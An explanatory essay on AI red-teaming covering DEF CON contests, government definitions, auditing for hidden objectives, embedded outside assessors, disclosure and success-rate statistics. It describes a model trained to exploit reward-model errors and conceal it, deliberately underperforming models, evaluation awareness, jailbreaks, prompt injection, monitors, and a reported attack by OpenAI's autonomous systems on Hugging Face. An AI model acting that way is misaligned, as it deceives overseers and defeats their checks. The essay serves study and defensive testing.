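Hackers have long held contests at DEF CON, an annual conference in Las Vegas. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted one there on AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models from several companies. Participants typed prompts to try to make a model misbehave, for example by confidently giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. A single bad output could be enough to complete a challenge.

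The 2024 contest had one model and stricter rules, as CSET (2024) described. Participants had to submit a report showing that the model departed significantly from its model card, the document where developers describe how the model and its safeguards should behave. Because a language model's replies vary at random, a single bad output no longer counted, and participants had to show statistically that their inputs were likely to produce bad outputs. They did this with Inspect, a free testing framework from the British government's AI Safety Institute. A team of judges read every report over the weekend.

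This brought the contest closer to security practice. A vulnerability lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids, so testers need to know what the owner forbids. In 2024 they could learn this, at least roughly, from the model card. The developer also received reports with evidence it could check, which are much more useful for repairs than a collection of offensive replies. But if a model behaved badly in a way its card didn't cover, that might not count as a flaw under these rules.

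The contests also helped settle what many people mean by "AI red-teaming". At the 2024 conference, CSET's researchers found that the term nearly always meant testing a language model with hostile prompts, though attendees with a security background still tended to think of breaking into networks. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a similar split in industry between cybersecurity red-teaming, which tests the technology around a model, and content red-teaming, which tests what the model produces.

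### A definition by executive order

The US government adopted a definition broad enough for both. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, "often in a controlled environment" and with the help of its developers. Dedicated red teams would usually do this testing with adversarial methods. The flaws could include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and "limitations". The definition had practical consequences because the order required developers of certain powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government.

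There is a good case that the order's definition describes a penetration test better than a red-team exercise. The owner of a system helps to plan a penetration test, whereas a red team usually works in secret so that it can test the defenders too. The definition does not mention defenders, secrecy or any particular attacker. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, where a security red team models an adversary, while penetration testers actively try to find vulnerabilities in a computer system.

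Collaboration is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because red teams also cooperate with the organisations they test. CISA's team had contacts inside the organisation it attacked and agreed with them on changes to the exercise.

The order's definition was also less precise than this view implies. It required neither the written scope of a penetration test nor proof that anyone could exploit a flaw. The words "often" and "most often" made the controlled setting, the developer's help and even the adversarial methods optional. The definition also included discriminatory answers and limitations, which a penetration tester would not normally report unless an attacker could use them to get in. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that it covered testing both for security and for whether the system worked as intended, and that it arguably included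 penetration tests, bug bounties and automated scanning. They seem to be right. The order's red-teaming was closer to a penetration test than to a red-team exercise, but the order used the term for testing in general.

The term remained in use after the order ended. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for government testing of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns companies that take part to expect more probing questions about their red-teaming results.

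### Blue teams that search and purple teams without an exercise

AI researchers have given red and blue teams new roles. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, a red team at Anthropic built a flawed model and four blue teams tried to work out what was wrong with it.

The flaw concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training in place of human judges. The red team made up documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. It trained the model on these documents, then to exploit 47 of the mistakes. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly. The red team also trained it not to reveal this tendency when questioned.

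Three blue teams received the model itself and a large sample of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 was invented. All three found those documents and identified the hidden objective. On one team, a single researcher did this in 90 minutes using a tool for inspecting the model's internal activity. The other two teams needed 10 and 31 hours of work in total. The fourth team could only send the model messages and failed to find the objective in more than 70 hours of work.

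Access to the training data probably made the difference, since one of the successful teams never looked inside the model. But there were only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, so the cause is uncertain. The test may also have been unusually easy for anyone with the data, because the documents stated the secret outright, whereas a real model might pick up a bad objective from many small influences that no search would find.

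Marks and colleagues compare their game to Capture the Flag, a hacking contest in which players look for hidden pieces of text. The red team's work also resembles that of Karger and Schell, who planted a trap door in Multics and waited to see whether anyone would find it. The blue teams were closer to a tiger team than to defenders, because their job was to investigate a suspect system, not to detect or stop an attack.

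Other researchers have also used red and blue teams. At Britain's AI Security Institute, a red team made models that deliberately underperformed in tests, and a blue team tried to detect them with ten methods. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, the red team trains two nearly identical models, one of them on data containing hidden harmful behaviour, and the blue team has to identify the compromised one.

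"Purple" has changed meaning in a different way. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (2021) stayed fairly close to the security meaning, with a purple team that would work with the red and blue teams to find out how attackers could get at a model and how to protect it. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) announced a collection of free tools for developers who build on openly available models. Meta explained the colour by saying that developers need to take both the attacker's and the defender's position.

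Meta's Purple Llama toolkit included tests for the red side, which measured how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. It also included Llama Guard for the blue side, a second model that checks the first model's inputs and outputs. Developers could use either without the other. Both could be useful in a purple-team exercise, but Meta used "purple" as a name for the toolkit and left it to developers to bring the two sides together.

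Microsoft came closer to the original practice with its Phi-3 language models. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the company repeatedly red-teamed and repaired the models in a "break-fix" cycle. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that purple-teaming, in which attack and defence are continual, may raise the cost of an attack more than a single round of red-teaming does, partly because repairs can introduce new risks.

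## What AI red-teaming left behind, and whether it matters

Research papers on AI red-teaming seldom describe work like the scan that led Microsoft's testers to the outdated video program. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on security red-teaming by the stages of an attack each covered. None of the AI papers covered scanning, vulnerability analysis or pre-engagement, when the testers and the owner agree on goals and rules. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the security papers did.

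A count of papers shows what researchers publish, which may differ from what testers do. Someone studying a new way to trick a chatbot has no client to agree rules with, and testers who do have clients rarely publish their reports. The finding that all 99 AI papers involved attacks on an AI component may also mean little, since that is probably why people call the work AI red-teaming. The missing stages are better evidence, because if AI testers routinely agreed on a scope and scanned the surrounding software, a few of the 99 papers should have mentioned it.

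### Attackers, systems and defenders

A security red team usually starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. The team doesn't have time to try everything, so it tries what a likely attacker would. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI researchers often leave out the threat model. Much of their criticism concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. A researcher may show that a new jailbreak works slightly more often than the last one without asking whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search. If they could, they gain almost nothing from the jailbreak.

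Leaving out the attacker is sometimes reasonable. A tester who plays a person in distress needs a good description of that person rather than of an attacker. An attack that nobody has tried yet can also be worth testing, and Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models as long as testers ground them in reality and follow them closely.

A model that works against its own developer is a stranger case, because the software itself is the adversary. Sinha and colleagues compared it to an employee who betrays the company, but in 2025 they thought such models posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. That view now looks too optimistic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), details of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, alarmed the field.

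The attack also showed how much a narrow scope can miss. Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the company uses the model.

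Sinha and colleagues make the same point about software. Parts that are safe on their own can be vulnerable in combination, and a careful designer can build a secure system from insecure parts. Someone who tests only the model may therefore miss a flaw in the surrounding program, or flag a reply that a filter would have stopped.

AI developers have defenders too. They run monitors, which are programs that flag anything suspicious a model does, and employ people to deal with the flags. A tester who only types hostile prompts learns little about either. There has been some progress. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it recently stress-tested its monitors with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that the two have preliminarily agreed to do so again. But in CISA's exercise the security product raised an alert and nobody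 read it. A stress test of the monitors would miss that kind of failure unless the testers also followed the alerts to the people on duty.

### The terms for outside assessors

Penetration testers work under rules of engagement that protect them from prosecution, but people who test AI models without an invitation often have no such protection. Sinha and colleagues report that leading AI companies' usage policies often fail to cover good-faith security research. A researcher who jailbreaks a public chatbot may be violating its terms of use, and the company could close the account or sue.

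In the autumn of 2026, two developers wrote terms for assessors they had chosen. Anthropic said in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

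OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. In November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The access turned out to be narrower than he had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one set of terms in detail:

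- For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read the models' written reasoning. They can also review some of OpenAI's internal tests.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove information that is not public.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

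Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thought access to employees mattered because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had also said there were no standards, but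 it promised broader access, so the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms were narrower.

A penetration tester would find many of these restrictions familiar. A hospital that hires testers also decides which machines they may attack, and it usually keeps their report private. The assessors at OpenAI can speak more freely. Transluce plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and both Transluce and Apollo can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

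The difference is in who relies on the result. A hospital commissions a test mainly to learn about its own systems, so if it sets too narrow a scope, it misleads itself. An AI developer's outside assessment is partly meant to reassure the public, who cannot check what the assessors were unable to see. Restrictions that are normal in a private test are therefore a bigger problem in an AI assessment. The agreements also do nothing for researchers who test a public chatbot uninvited and without legal protection.

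### One flaw at two companies

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it before making it public. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which the warning did not reach everyone, or did not lead to action. Milad Nasr and other researchers found a way to make a language model reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

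As Sinha and colleagues suggest, better coordination might have prevented this. In ordinary security, a coordinating body can pass a report to every company whose product contains the flaw. AI developers need something similar because they build their models in similar ways, so an attack on one may well work on another. But a warning helps only if the company that receives it tests its own models and acts on the result. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to be willing both to share vulnerabilities and to repair them.

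The 2026 agreements cover only part of this. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That protects users of the model under test, but a competitor whose model has the same weakness may not hear of it until the report comes out. If Transluce found the weakness only in an internal model, it could not mention it in its public report.

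Flaws are even harder to deal with in models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Sinha and colleagues suggest keeping these flaws secret for longer and coordinating more widely. A longer delay gives people more time to prepare defences, but it leaves users of the flawed copies unaware of the danger.

### Weaknesses without a patch

When Microsoft's testers reported an old version of FFmpeg, the developers could install a newer one. Many weaknesses in AI models have no comparable fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied altered images that fool image classifiers, but Sinha and colleagues say this work has led to little progress in preventing the errors.

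Part of the trouble is that there may be no single mistake to correct, such as a missing check on user input, because a large model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters. The developer can train the model to refuse the tester's prompt, but repeating that prompt afterwards shows little about how the model will respond to a reworded version.

Security has a few problems like this. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its memory cache, and an attacker can use those traces to work out secret data. Engineers call this family of vulnerabilities Spectre and have no general fix for it, because the guessing makes the processors fast.

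Internet routing is another case. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach, but the protocol has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. A network can therefore claim someone else's addresses and divert their traffic. The protocol is insecure by design, but it can't be replaced because so many networks depend on it.

In both cases, engineers block the particular attacks they know about, make new ones harder, and add further defences in case the first fail. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also want testers to record a general weakness separately from each instance of it, as security catalogues do. In Microsoft's email assistant, the general weakness was that the model confused instructions with other text, and the instance was the scammer's link. The developer may be unable to fix the weakness, but can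 stop the assistant from showing links from strangers' emails.

Still, most computer-security vulnerabilities have a patch, and Spectre and internet routing are exceptions. Weaknesses without a patch are common in AI models, so a finding about a model will more often lead to a decision about what to let the model do than to a repair.

### How a finding becomes a rate

Since a model's replies vary at random, a tester needs to know how often an attack works. Suppose it works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

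1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on each attempt, an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly see it fail.

The same calculation shows what a tester can conclude from a run of failures. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, 300 tries would all fail about 5 per cent of the time, so a tester who sees no success in 300 tries can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is three divided by the number of tries, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row. Even at that rate, a million attempts would produce about 100 successes.

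Whether an attack's success rate is tolerable depends on how many times someone can try it, so the threat model and the defenders matter again. If a monitor closes the attacker's account after five tries, an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. An attacker who can keep opening new accounts will almost certainly succeed eventually.

The formula fails when the tries are not independent. For example, if developers set a model to choose the most likely word every time, the same prompt produces nearly the same reply, so 300 tries provide little more evidence than one.

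An average over many prompts can also mislead. Suppose one prompt in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but a tester who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. The chance rises to 63 per cent if the tester picks at random from all 100 prompts for each try.

Real attackers learn from each refusal rather than picking prompts at random, so their chances may improve as they go, and a success rate measured with fixed prompts would then be too low. More tries also don't help if the model behaves differently under test. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the limits of examining only the finished model.

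### The dispute over the template

Not everyone agrees that randomness means AI needs its own kind of testing. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 post for CISA, treat AI red-teaming as a branch of software testing, which has dealt with unpredictable and dangerous failures for decades. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Race conditions occur unpredictably, and programmers may struggle to find the code responsible.

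The software-testing view has the advantage of covering harm without an attacker, as with the Therac-25, so it easily includes a chatbot that fails a person in distress. Spring and Bawa are less convincing when they appeal to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding how every program will behave. People can still prove things about a particular program, and designers kept security kernels small to make such proofs easier. Nobody has a comparable proof about everything a large language model might say. Software testers also check a program against a statement of what it should do, but no developer can write a complete one for a chatbot that people use for almost anything.

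Sinha and colleagues propose making AI red-teaming a branch of security red-teaming. They argue that attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the software around it. As developers build models into larger systems, more of the weaknesses will come from the connections between the model and the rest of the system. Security testers have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices. They also have tools, legal agreements and disclosure bodies that AI testers would otherwise have to create.

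Sinha and colleagues also want security teams to learn from AI specialists. They would bring in psychologists to judge harm to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists to judge whether a system could help someone make weapons. That is sensible, but it implies that much of the work lies outside ordinary security testing, which mostly deals with harm to organisations.

Others want separate institutions for AI, including its own disclosure centres and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). They worry that security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. The lack of patches supports their case, because a disclosure system that sets a deadline for repairs does not suit a weakness that nobody can repair. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI and ordinary software have the same kind of vulnerabilities, even if the systems themselves differ in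 kind, because an attacker takes the easiest route through both. That argument applies well to the server behind a chatbot but poorly to an image generator that reinforces stereotypes when nobody is attacking it.

The 2026 assessments support both sides. Their agreed scopes and disclosure periods resemble those of security testing. But Apollo Research is also examining whether training gives OpenAI's models an incentive to undermine the controls on them, which has no equivalent in penetration testing.

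Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that both fields are too narrow. They see red-teaming as a way of questioning assumptions, and attacks on a finished product as only a small part of it. One of their examples is a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War to challenge prevailing opinions. For AI, they propose red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. Before anyone writes code, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, how people might misuse the system, and what it must never do.

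Some mistakes do start that early, and testers who receive a finished chatbot are in a poor position to ask whether anyone should have built it. Eligible Receiver was also useful partly because it exposed confusion over who should respond. The history supports their view less well. Majumdar and colleagues trace red-teaming to Prussian war games, which were simulated battles, so attacking seems to be at least as old a part of red-teaming as questioning assumptions.

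Broad questions are also easier to ignore than proof that an attack works, such as a stolen password. Managers at the organisation that CISA tested carried on after their own staff warned them about the outdated server.
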